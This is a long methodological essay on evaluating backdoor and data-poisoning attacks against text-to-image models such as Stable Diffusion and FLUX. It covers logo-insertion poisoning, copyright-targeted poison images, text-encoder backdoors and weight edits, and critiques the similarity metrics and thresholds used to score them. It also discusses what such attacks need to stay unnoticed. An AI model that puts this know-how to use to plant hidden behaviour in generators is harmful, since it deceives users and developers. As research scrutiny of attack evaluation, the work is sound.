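A logo may cover only a small part of an otherwise ordinary picture. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) edited logos into training images so that the trained model would add the logos to its pictures without any trigger. For example, a prompt for a backpack on a sunny hill might produce a backpack with the attacker's logo on it.

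Comparing whole images would usually miss the logo, because the embedding of the backpack picture mostly reflects the backpack and the hill and so won't be close to the logo's embedding. Resizing also removes detail. If an encoder takes images 224 pixels wide, a 60-pixel-wide logo in a 1,024-pixel-wide picture shrinks to about 13 pixels. Adding a logo has little effect on the similarity score. The training images that Jang and colleagues edited only to add a logo still had an average CLIP similarity of about 0.97 to the originals.

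They therefore look for the logo first and compare only that part of the image:

1. OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a written description, searches the image for anything that matches the word "logo" and draws a box around each candidate. The program accepts even very doubtful candidates, to avoid missing the real logo.
2. The program cuts out each box that is large enough and embeds it with DINOv2, a later version of DINO.
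3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the cut-out and each of several reference pictures of the logo, then averages the results.
4. The image is a success if any box has an average above 0.5.

For a box $b$ with embedding $e_b$, and $R$ reference pictures with embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_R$, the score is

$$S(b)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\cos(e_b,r_k)$$

The references include versions of the logo in other styles, because the generator may draw it in black and white or as part of a painting. Jang and colleagues added these partly because the yellow Hugging Face logo often matched other yellow circles. Averaging over the references reduces such mistakes, but it can reject a good logo. If a cut-out has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 to three references, its average is 0.47 and it fails, even though it closely matches one of them.

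Checking many boxes creates the opposite risk, that an image without the logo counts as a success. If each box without the logo independently had a 1% chance of passing, an image with 20 such boxes would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of counting as a success. The reported success rates have no baseline from a model trained on clean images, which would show how often this happens.

The main score is the logo inclusion rate (LIR), the share of 100 generated images in which the program finds the logo. The prompts for these images are new to the model and don't mention logos. The table gives averages over eight invented logos for Stable Diffusion XL models trained on Midjourney pictures or tarot cards.

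| Measure | Logo in 25% of training images | Logo in 50% | Logo in 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIR, Midjourney | 10.50% | 25.63% | 45.00% |
| LIR, tarot | 14.25% | 21.25% | 39.68% |
| FAE, Midjourney | 28.00 | 19.50 | 10.38 |
| FAE, tarot | 82.25 | 42.50 | 28.00 |

When every training image contained the logo, the newer generator FLUX had inclusion rates of 23.88% and 33.88%. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the generators by these numbers because the generators differ in design and image size.

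Their first-attack epoch isn't comparable with SilentBadDiffusion's either. They generate four images per epoch instead of nine, so an attack that works on 10% of images has a 34% chance of being detected at each epoch instead of 61%. For the Midjourney data, they also measure the first-attack epoch with a single prompt, about a backpack, which gives the logo an obvious place to appear. They measure the inclusion rate on more varied scenes.

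*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another attack on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which plants prompts containing logos in a store of earlier work that an image service reuses to save time. The paper uses a simpler rule for success, reporting how many users' prompts match a planted one and, separately, how often the resulting image contains a visible logo. The two figures show whether a failed attack never reached the user's image or reached it without producing a recognisable logo.

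To check their detector, Jang and colleagues showed people and GPT-4o images in which it had found the logo. Both agreed with 85% of its detections. The evaluators saw the reference logo, but their form asked whether the image contained "a logo or a symbol", so some may have said yes to a different symbol. If 85% of detections are correct, an inclusion rate of 45% means that about 38% of images contain the logo and 7% are false detections.

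The true rate could still be higher than 45%, because nobody checked the images in which the detector found no logo. *Silent Branding Attack* acknowledges that the detector can miss highly stylised logos. If it missed a logo in 20% of the images it didn't flag, the true rate would rise by 11 percentage points to about 49%. Asking people to check a random sample of all the generated images would reveal both missed logos and false detections.

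## How the choice of image encoder changes the result

Encoders give different similarity scores to the same two pictures because training makes them sensitive to different changes. An encoder learns to give matching items similar embeddings, but the definition of a match varies between encoders. Each encoder learns to ignore features that usually differ within a match and to keep those that distinguish one match from another.

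### What each encoder can and can't see

The table applies this rule to the main types of encoder. The last two columns show what we would expect from each encoder's training, but individual models can differ.

| Encoder | A match in training | Changes that should barely lower the score | Changes that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | An image and its caption | Details that captions rarely mention, such as exact layout | A different kind of object or scene |
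| DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 | Two crops of one image | Framing and position | A different object, even of the same kind |
| SSCD | An image and an edited copy | Cropping, flipping, recolouring | A second photo of the same object |
| DreamSim | Two images that people find alike | Details that people overlook | Changes that people notice |
| Style encoder | Two works in one style | What the picture shows | Different brushwork or colours |
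| Face encoder | Two photos of one person | Pose, lighting, expression | A different person |

CLIP's training does little to make it encode anatomy, because the caption "a wolf in the snow" fits a badly drawn wolf as well as a good one. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) tested how much CLIP leaves out. For each of 200 real photos, the researchers steered Stable Diffusion towards an image with almost the same CLIP embedding. Every generated image was closer to its source photo in CLIP's embedding space than any other photo in the source's dataset was. In one set of examples, the cosine similarities were all above 0.99.

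Three graduate students then rated how well the images resembled their sources, and the average was only about 2.5 out of 4. One wolf had its body parts in the wrong places, and a picture based on a grey fox was unrecognisable. This is a worst case, since the program searched specifically for images that CLIP would match. But it shows that a CLIP similarity of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a copy, or even a recognisable picture.

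DINO is trained without captions, so its training doesn't push images of all cats towards the same embedding. It should therefore be better than CLIP at recognising a particular object and may be worse at recognising a style, which captions often name. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a small test that fit this. The test uses 48 images of four objects on four backgrounds in three styles. An encoder scores higher when images that share an attribute come first in its similarity ranking. For objects, DINOv2 scored 13.5, DINOv3 12.1 and CLIP 9.4. For styles the order reversed, with 13.1 for CLIP, 7.1 for DINOv3 and 6.8 for DINOv2. Gaps of a few points on 48 images are weak evidence, and all these scores are poor. A model given the attribute's name along with the image scored above 80 on both.

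SSCD can recognise heavily edited copies, and *MONET* uses it to find those with flips, large crops, colour shifts, watermarks or replaced backgrounds. Its scores also run lower than CLIP's, partly because of how it is trained. In *A Self Supervised Descriptor* (2022), the supplement to the SSCD paper, Pizzi and colleagues show that one term in the training objective spreads the embeddings over the whole space. If 512-number embeddings pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated images would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. Real images are less evenly spread, but unrelated pairs still score near the bottom of the scale. CLIP's objective has no such term, and its image embeddings cluster in one region, so two pictures with little in common can have a high cosine similarity.

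DreamSim is a 2023 measure that combines several encoders. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), its developers joined the embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open re-creation of CLIP) and DINO, then fine-tuned the result on human judgements of similarity. It reports a distance instead of a similarity:

$$D(I_1,I_2)=1-\cos\big(E(I_1),E(I_2)\big)$$

$E$ is the combined embedding, and a lower $D$ means that the images are more alike.

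Style and face encoders measure narrower kinds of similarity. A style encoder can give a high score to two paintings of different subjects by the same artist, so it would be a poor test of whether a generator copied one of them. A face encoder compares people's faces and is largely unaffected by the rest of the picture. It would have suited one of the MixBridge attacks, whose target was a particular person's face.

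### The same poison images under three encoders

To check that SilentBadDiffusion's poison images don't resemble the protected pictures too closely, Wang and colleagues found the most similar poison image and the most similar clean training image for each protected picture. They measured similarity with three encoders and averaged the results.

| Encoder | Nearest clean image (Pokémon) | Nearest poison image (Pokémon) | Nearest poison image (Midjourney) |
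|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.434 |
| CLIP | 0.878 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| DINO | 0.778 | 0.748 | 0.732 |

The paper concludes that the poison is unlikely to look like infringement because "the average values are below 0.5". Only the SSCD average is below 0.5. With CLIP and DINO, the average similarity is above that threshold for the nearest poison image and also for the nearest clean image. Even with SSCD, the average is 0.44, so some protected pictures could still have a poison image that scores above 0.5.

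The SSCD result is also partly circular. The attack scores every new poison image with SSCD and generates a replacement if the score is too high, so a low SSCD score afterwards mainly confirms that this filter worked. CLIP and DINO are a better check because the attack didn't use them for filtering. With both encoders, the nearest clean image was closer to the protected picture than the nearest poison image was. The claim that the poison stands out less than ordinary training images therefore holds with all three encoders, but the claim about 0.5 depends on the encoder.

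The precision of these averages is unclear because Wang and colleagues describe the Pokémon figures in one place as averages over 400 pictures and in another as averages over the 20 targets of their main experiment. The figures in both places are identical to four decimal places, so one description is probably wrong. If the averages cover only 20 pictures, DINO's gap of 0.03 between clean and poison images could be noise.

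### Does the ranking test favour SSCD?

Wang and colleagues chose SSCD because of a ranking test. For each protected picture, they sorted the whole poisoned training set by similarity to that picture and noted the position of the nearest poison image. The average position was 17.78 with SSCD, 19.45 with DINO and 73.68 with CLIP, and they took the lowest number to mean the best detector.

This makes some sense, because each poison image, unlike the clean images, contains a piece cut from the protected picture, so a good copy detector should rank the poison images nearer the top. CLIP does clearly worse than the other two. But SSCD's lead over DINO is less than two places in a set of more than 842 images, and the paper gives no margin of error. A few pictures whose poison ranks very low can also change the average rank a lot.

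The SSCD filter replaced the poison images that SSCD scored as most similar, which removed the ones SSCD would have ranked highest in the test. SSCD's true advantage may therefore be larger than the measured one.

The more serious problem is that the ranking test doesn't show whether the encoder separates successful copies made by the attacked model from failed ones, which is what Wang and colleagues needed to know. The test includes no images of either kind. It ranks poison images, which are meant not to infringe, so an infringement detector need not rank them near the top. Wang and colleagues even require every poison image to be less similar to the protected picture than the closest clean image is. The test can't be used to set a similarity threshold either, because an image can have the same rank whether its similarity is 0.44 or 0.81.

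### Where the 0.5 threshold came from

Wang and colleagues base their threshold on two earlier studies of copying by image generators. They say these studies showed that an SSCD score above 0.5 indicates copyright infringement. One of them, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), looked for copied training data in models trained on flowers, celebrity faces, ImageNet photos and LAION, a large collection of images from the web.

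The other, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), makes a more cautious claim. It compared part of the training data with images generated from real users' prompts. About 1,200 images, or 1.2%, had a match that scored above 0.5, and the paper says that these "may be duplicates". Some images with simple textures scored high without being copies. According to the paper, the search probably also missed some real copies. "May be duplicates" is a reasonable description for a first search through a large collection, but it is a much weaker claim than infringement.

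According to *MONET*, which uses the same version of SSCD as Wang and colleagues, SSCD's developers recommend a higher threshold of 0.75, at which 90% of flagged pairs in the DISC2021 test collection were real copies. Pizzi and colleagues describe DISC2021 as containing 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies. Both software and people made the edits to the query images.

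This doesn't prove that 0.5 is too low for attacks. DISC2021 has 50 billion query-reference pairs, and only about one in 5 million is a true match. Searching it requires a strict threshold to keep chance matches from outnumbering true ones. An attack study compares perhaps 100 generated images with one target, so chance matches are much less of a concern.

But the images in an attack study aren't a random sample either. An unpoisoned model given SilentBadDiffusion's trigger prompt, which lists the picture's elements, may draw something similar without copying. DISC2021 doesn't include such images. Its copies are also edited versions of existing files, whereas a generator redraws the picture from scratch. Neither the 0.5 nor the 0.75 threshold comes from a test on the images that attack studies need to classify.

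SSCD's intended role is different too. Pizzi and colleagues designed it for the first of two stages, in which an encoder shortlists possible copies. A second method then checks each candidate, often by matching small local features between the two images. The attack studies count passing the first stage as a success.

Some researchers avoid choosing a cutoff. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the 95th percentile of the SSCD similarities between generated and training images. A model with a value of 0.6 produces closer matches at the top of its range than a model with a value of 0.4. By definition, 5% of the similarities are above this value for every model, so researchers can use it to compare models but not to tell how many images are copies.

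### The Getty pair

Wang and colleagues also tested SSCD on an example from the lawsuit that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The example consists of a photo and a generated image resembling it. SSCD gives the pair a similarity of 0.47, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that SSCD works and that 0.5 is a reasonable threshold.

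However, the pair is not a copy by their own rule. If SilentBadDiffusion had produced the generated image, they would have counted it as a failure. The score of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 threshold, but a success rate counts a near miss the same as any other failure.

Lowering the threshold enough to include the Getty pair would also include many pairs of ordinary Pokémon drawings. The average Pokémon picture has a similarity of 0.486 to its nearest neighbour in the clean training set, which is higher than the Getty pair's score. SSCD probably gives high scores to simple cartoons with similar layouts for the same reason that it gave false matches on simple textures. Photos and cartoons would need different thresholds.

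The Getty pair is also a single example, and its appearance in a lawsuit doesn't establish that it infringes copyright. To support a threshold, a researcher would need many pairs that people had labelled as copies or non-copies.

### How encoders compare with people

Li and colleagues had better evidence for choosing SSCD over CLIP in *VA3* because they looked at generated copies. They compared images from two models, only one of which had trained on the protected picture, and SSCD separated the two sets more clearly than CLIP did. CLIP also gave some example images that didn't infringe higher similarity scores than some that did.

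Their comparison covers only ten protected pictures and relies on looking at charts and examples. Since they ran both models themselves, they could have made it more exact by calculating how often a random image from the model trained on the picture scored higher than a random image from the other model. A useless encoder would get 50% and a perfect one close to 100%, and the result would not depend on any threshold.

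*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026) compares several measures with a large set of human judgements. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues showed people three generated images and asked which was the most different overall. The table gives the percentage agreement between each measure and a randomly chosen person, and results on two older tests that ask which of two images is closer to a reference. LPIPS is an older measure that compares a network's internal activations for two images. Qwen3-VL-Embedding is a recent general-purpose encoder, and TPIPS is the team's fine-tuned version of it.

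| Measure | BAPPS (small distortions) | NIGHTS (larger changes) | New test (most different of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 76.4 | 53.9 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (8 billion parameters) | 65.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| TPIPS | 67.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first two tests and 33% on the third. Each specialised measure does best on the kind of data its developers trained it on, although LPIPS leads DreamSim by only 0.1 points on BAPPS. The new test is the fairest comparison of LPIPS, DreamSim and the untuned Qwen encoder. DreamSim does best of the three on that test, although the Qwen encoder is about 30 times its size.

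DreamSim did much worse when people judged a single aspect, such as pose or lighting. Across all aspects, its agreement with people was 50.5%, compared with 67.5% between two randomly chosen people. This is partly unavoidable, because DreamSim gives the same score whichever aspect is being judged. An attack meant to reproduce a character's pose therefore needs a different measure from one meant to reproduce a colour scheme.

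An encoder can agree with people more often than the 67.5% rate at which they agree with each other. If three out of five people choose one image and two choose another, two random people agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice agrees with 60% of them. Because people often disagree about similarity, even a perfect encoder's choices would sometimes differ from any given person's.

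Larger models are not always better. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues also tested how well encoders and vision-language models could predict which of two outputs from image-editing, 3D and similar programs people found closer to a reference image. This task is more like scoring an attack, because every comparison has a fixed reference. The vision-language models took a pair of images as input and rated their similarity from 0 to 10.

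| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Most different of three | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 2 | 56.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 8 | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, rating from 0 to 10 | 2 | 51.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, rating from 0 to 10 | 8 | 54.5 | 59.2 |
| InternVL3.5, rating from 0 to 10 | 1 | 45.4 | 65.8 |
| InternVL3.5, rating from 0 to 10 | 14 | 54.2 | 57.0 |

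Quadrupling the size of the Qwen encoder barely changed its score on the reference test. The larger versions of the two models that gave ratings did much worse on this test than the smaller versions, though they did better with three images. On pictures of a scene from a new viewpoint, the largest InternVL model agreed with people only 23.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, possibly because whole-number ratings left many pairs tied. DreamSim scored 72.9% on the full reference test, just below the much larger GPT-5.4 at 73.7%.

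Another weakness of similarity ratings from vision-language models is that they can depend on the order of the two images. Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025), in *PAIRBENCH*, found this in most such models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, because the formula treats both embeddings alike. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging the ratings from both orders.

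Their comparison doesn't include SSCD, and finding the most similar image is a different task from deciding whether an image is a copy. Copy-detection research provides more relevant evidence on copies. *Towards Image Copy Detection at E Commerce Scale* reports that encoders which summarise a whole image have trouble separating near-duplicates from images that merely share a subject. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) shows that embedding length also matters. With one small version of SSCD, accuracy at ranking copies rose from 64.1 to 76.6 as the embedding grew from 64 numbers to 256, but only to 77.4 with 512.

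Comparing two images directly finds more copies than comparing their embeddings. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2025) describes a newer detector in both forms. With thresholds set so that 90% of detections were correct, the embedding version found 68.4% of the copies in DISC2021, and the version that examines both images together found 83.9%. Direct comparison is slower, but an attack study could use it because it has only a few hundred images to check.

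The supplement, *Tracing Copied Pixels* (2025), explains why a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. One common accuracy measure ranks the candidates separately for each query, so an encoder can do well even if its scores run much higher for some queries than for others. Another ranks all the pairs together and penalises such differences, so it is the only one of the two that helps in judging a fixed threshold like 0.5.

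### When averages agree but single images don't

The choice of encoder may hardly matter in practice, and *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. The researchers had 32 AI systems illustrate the next page of 900 children's stories and compared the results with the real pages. Across the systems, average DreamSim distance and average CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.98. Since a lower distance means a closer match, the two measures ranked the systems almost identically.

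The two measures aren't independent, since DreamSim includes CLIP. Some of the 32 systems also share components or images, so they provide less evidence than 32 separate systems would. The main limitation is that each point in the correlation is an average over up to 900 images. Discussing related results, Hyeon and colleagues warn that correlations between such averages don't measure agreement on individual examples.

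A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each encoder's score for an image is the quality of the system plus a random amount for that image, and that the two encoders' random amounts are unrelated. Let system quality have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the random amounts one of 0.10. Averaging 900 images shrinks the random part to 0.10/√900 ≈ 0.003, so the correlation between the averages is

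$$r=\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.10^2/900}\approx 0.996$$

Among images from the same system, the correlation between the two encoders' scores is 0 in this example. If that system's average score equals the threshold for both encoders, half of the images pass under each encoder, but half of the images pass under one and fail under the other. Real encoders agree better than this. The example only shows that this much disagreement is possible even when the correlation between system averages is 0.98.

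Such disagreements may cancel out in an overall success rate, but they matter more when the result depends on a few images. SilentBadDiffusion's first-attack epoch, for instance, depends on the best of nine images.

A high correlation also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. If CLIP similarity were always 0.5 plus half the SSCD similarity, the two would have a correlation of 1, but an SSCD score of 0.2 would correspond to a CLIP score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack whose images all scored 0.2 under SSCD would have a success rate of 0% with SSCD and 100% with CLIP.

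### Setting a threshold for a particular encoder

To make a threshold meaningful, a researcher can first measure how the encoder scores images whose status is already clear:

1. Compare each target with unrelated images of the same general type. For a Pokémon target, these should be other Pokémon, since landscape photos would make the test too easy.
2. Generate images from an unpoisoned model with the same prompts that will test the attack, and compare them with the target. This catches lookalikes that come from the prompt alone.
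3. Collect known copies. Cropped and recoloured versions of the target are easy to make, but they aren't enough, because a generator's mistakes look different. A model deliberately trained on the target until it reproduces it can supply more realistic copies, which people should confirm.
4. Choose a threshold that few of the unpoisoned model's images pass, and record how many of the known copies pass it.

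The following invented numbers show the result for two encoders, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images, average similarity | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.07) |
| Unpoisoned model's images | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.72 (0.05) |
| Known copies | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.90 (0.04) |
| Threshold that 1% of the unpoisoned model's images pass | 0.44 | 0.84 |
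| Known copies that pass this threshold | 99% | 94% |
| Unpoisoned model's images that pass 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |

The thresholds of 0.44 for encoder A and 0.84 for encoder B have the same false-positive rate. If the threshold were 0.5 for both, an attack that had no effect would appear completely successful with encoder B. A threshold based only on unrelated images would also be too low. For encoder A, 1% of unrelated images would pass a threshold of about 0.19, but so would more than three quarters of the unpoisoned model's images.

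The last step also gives the two error rates needed to correct a success rate, as with any other judge. If the measured success rate is 40% with encoder B at its threshold of 0.84, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.01)/(0.94 − 0.01) ≈ 42%. If the scores of copies and non-copies overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them, and the study needs another encoder or human judges.

Researchers should still look at the images near the threshold. *MONET* did this for SSCD by sorting pairs into bins 0.05 wide and inspecting random pairs from each bin. An attack study could do the same with its generated images and report how the success rate changes if the threshold moves up or down by one bin.

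It also helps to measure directly what an encoder ignores. To test vision-language models, Feizi and colleagues built image pairs in which the second image was almost identical to the first, had a known change such as rotation, blur or altered colours, or was unrelated. The same pairs would work for testing an encoder. If blurring a target image lowers its similarity to the original by 0.02 and replacing the main object lowers it by 0.03, the encoder is a bad choice for measuring an attack that replaces objects.

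Researchers should choose the encoder before they see the results, since anyone who tries several can report the most flattering one. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), a study of how people rewrite prompts to reproduce a target image, preregistered both CLIP similarity and DreamSim as measures. Its main text uses CLIP because more readers know it. An attack study doing the same would also need to fix a success threshold for each encoder, using images separate from those it later tests.

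## What a success score leaves out

A success score measures only whether the attacker's target appears, even if the judge never makes a mistake. To stay hidden, an attack also has to preserve the rest of what the user asked for. If someone asks for a dog in an upturned umbrella and gets a cat on a plain background, they will probably suspect a fault because the umbrella is missing too, whereas a cat in the umbrella looks more like an ordinary mistake. The attack must also avoid making images from other prompts worse. Most people who use the model will never type the trigger, and if their pictures get worse, they may stop using it or its developer may investigate.

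Researchers measure content preservation on images generated from prompts with the trigger, and clean performance on images from prompts that the attack was not meant to affect. Some attackers don't need both, because preservation doesn't matter when the goal is to replace the whole scene.

### Counting what survives in a triggered image

Lin and colleagues measure content preservation with a preservation success rate (PSR). This is the average share of GPT-4o's questions about the unattacked part of the prompt that get the answer "yes":

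$$\mathrm{PSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{q_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of questions about image $i$, and $a_i$ is the number that GPT-4o answers with "yes".

A high preservation rate doesn't mean that the attack worked. If a backdoor never activates, the model still draws what the user asked for, so its preservation rate will be about as high as a clean model's. Readers therefore also need the attack success rate, and a clean model's preservation rate as a baseline. If a clean model gets 87% of the details right, an attack with 85% preservation has barely reduced the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues' results for replaced objects don't include an unattacked model, so this comparison isn't possible for the attacks below.

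### Turning dogs into cats

In 2025, Lin and colleagues compared five attacks meant to turn a dog into a cat in generated images. The relative ranking of three of them, Rickrolling, the textual-inversion attack and EvilEdit, depends on the measure. Rickrolling, by Struppek and colleagues, retrains the text encoder. The textual-inversion attack teaches the model a new "word" for the target and leaves the rest of the text encoder unchanged. EvilEdit changes some of the generator's weights directly, without poisoned training data.

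| Measure | Order of the three attacks, highest first |
|---|---|
| Success rate, by an image classifier | Rickrolling (95.4%), textual inversion, EvilEdit (37.1%) |
| Target CLIP score | EvilEdit, Rickrolling, textual inversion |
| Preservation | EvilEdit (85.3%) far ahead of Rickrolling (5.5%) |

Among all five attacks, textual inversion was second on success rate and last on target CLIP score, while EvilEdit had the highest CLIP score.

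Rickrolling's preservation is probably low because Lin and colleagues set its target to the whole sentence "A photo of a cat", so the attack replaced the user's entire request. The 5.5% doesn't show that an attack on the text encoder must destroy the scene. Struppek and colleagues also have a version of the attack that changes only an attribute, such as the style.

The same configuration probably raised Rickrolling's success rate, because a classifier trained on ImageNet can label a plain photo of a cat more easily than a picture of a cat in an umbrella on a crowded beach. If so, Rickrolling scored higher for removing the scene that the attack was supposed to keep.

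EvilEdit probably ranks first on target CLIP score because the score compares each image with text that includes the rest of the user's prompt. An image that keeps the prompt's umbrella and beach matches much of that text even if it still shows a dog instead of a cat, so EvilEdit earns some of its score even when the attack fails. Rickrolling's images match little of the text besides the word "cat".

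Lin and colleagues don't explain why textual inversion drops from second to last. The new word may dominate the prompt, so that the model draws a cat and leaves out the rest. Or the model may draw cats that the classifier recognises but that CLIP scores as a poor match for "a cat", because the attack uses only a few pictures to teach the model its target. A researcher could test this by also using CLIP to compare the images with the short text "a cat". If the attack scored well on the short text and badly on the full prompt, the missing scene would be the cause of the drop.

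The classifier's 37.1% score for EvilEdit is doubtful. GPT-4o detected a cat in 61.1% of the same images, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's difficulty with busy scenes. If GPT-4o was right and the classifier had no false positives, the classifier detected 37.1/61.1 ≈ 61% of the cats, roughly in line with its poor record on ordinary dogs.

The choice of judge matters much less for Rickrolling. It scored 95.4% with the classifier, so another judge could raise its score by at most 4.6 points, whereas switching to GPT-4o raised EvilEdit's score by 24. The same switch would therefore cut Rickrolling's lead from 58 points to at most 39. Rickrolling would probably still be ahead, but much of the original gap came from the judge.

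EvilEdit's preservation rate includes images in which the attack failed, and these are likely to have kept everything the user asked for. If GPT-4o's estimate of a 61.1% success rate is correct and each image counts equally, the failed images can contribute at most 38.9 points to the 85.3%. The images with a cat must then have an average preservation of at least (85.3 − 38.9)/61.1 ≈ 76%. By similar reasoning, Rickrolling's successful images average at most 5.5/95.4 ≈ 6%. The large difference between the two attacks is therefore real, even if EvilEdit's 85.3% is somewhat too high.

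### Clean performance: FID and LPIPS

To check prompts without the trigger, backdoor studies often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. The program embeds every image with Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and then summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its embeddings. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), a paper that criticises the measure, gives the formula as

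$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the mean embeddings of the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. If an embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

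FID does not measure whether images match their prompts. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* that a model which drew a perfect cat for every dog prompt and a perfect dog for every cat prompt would have an FID near zero, because the set as a whole would contain the right animals. This is a problem for studies of poisoning, because some attackers want to swap concepts in this way.

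Damage to a few prompts also barely changes the FID. In the one-number version, suppose real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If an attack shifted every generated image by 10, the FID would be 100. If it shifted only 1% of them, the mean would move by 0.1 and the standard deviation would rise to about 5.1, giving an FID of about 0.02.

The number of images can have a much larger effect than that. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, treated real ImageNet photos as if a generator had made them and compared them with the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photos, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. An attack study that used 10,000 images for the backdoored model and took the clean model's FID from a paper that used 50,000 could therefore report damage that didn't exist. *FLD+* (2024) reports that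 compressing or resizing the images can also change FID significantly, so both models' images need identical processing.

FID is also a poor predictor of which recent generators people prefer. Koo and colleagues ranked nine of them by FID, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and compared the ranking with votes from a public leaderboard. FID put only 15 of the 36 pairs in the right order (42%), which is worse than guessing. People liked FLUX.1 most and Stable Diffusion 1.5 least, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the slightly better FID (10.41 against 10.45). On a benchmark of mostly older and weaker generators, FID ordered 87% of pairs correctly.

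Inception-v3 itself may be part of the reason. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* argues that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier findings that FID underrates diffusion models' pictures of faces and can mislead on image collections whose contents differ a lot from ImageNet's. A backdoor that made every picture slightly blurry might therefore do more harm than its FID suggests.

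A single FID also doesn't show what kind of damage occurred. A poisoned model might draw deformed dogs, or good dogs of only one breed, and both would raise the score. Vashist and colleagues propose two averages instead. One is the distance from each generated image to the nearest real image, which rises when pictures look wrong. The other is the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, which rises when the model stops drawing some kinds of picture. They tested these averages on ordinary generators, not attacked ones, but the averages would suit attack studies because they are made up of distances for individual images. A researcher could calculate them for dogs alone, using only real dogs for comparison, and a model that drew cats for "dog" would score badly.

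LPIPS, the other common measure, compares images in pairs. To measure clean performance, a researcher gives the clean and attacked models the same prompt and the same starting noise, and then compares the two pictures. A network processes both, and at several of its layers $l$ the program compares the activations at each position:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat{a}^{x}_{l,h,w}-\hat{a}^{y}_{l,h,w}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

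Here $\hat{a}^{x}_{l,h,w}$ is the list of normalised activations for image $x$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The weights $w_l$ are trained to fit human judgements and set how much each activation counts. Two identical images score 0.

With the same noise, a model whose ordinary behaviour hasn't changed should produce the same pictures as before, so an LPIPS near 0 is good evidence that the attack didn't change the output for those prompts. A high value is harder to interpret. If the attacked model draws an equally good dog on the other side of the picture, the user has lost nothing, but the activations differ at nearly every position the dog occupied. A picture with a cat in the dog's old place could get a better score, even though the prompt asked for a dog. Koo and colleagues note that LPIPS, like FID, doesn't take the prompt into account.

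Some change in a model's images is normal after any further training. A useful baseline would be a clean model fine-tuned for just as long on unpoisoned data. The LPIPS between its images and the original model's shows how much change occurs without the attack.

### Damage close to the target

FID, LPIPS and the CLIP score on ordinary captions are usually averages over general prompts. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) argues that such averages hide serious damage to how the model handles prompts about the attacker's target, even when those prompts contain no trigger.

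One test used the version of Rickrolling that changes an image attribute. A backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 made pictures black and white when the prompt contained a trigger. When prompts openly asked for black-and-white pictures without the trigger, the model often failed to produce them. For example, a request for a black-and-white photo of a cat produced a colour one.

Their method, SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift), measures this in two steps. The first looks only at the text encoder. For each prompt $x$, it compares the embedding from the clean encoder with the one from the backdoored encoder:

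$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

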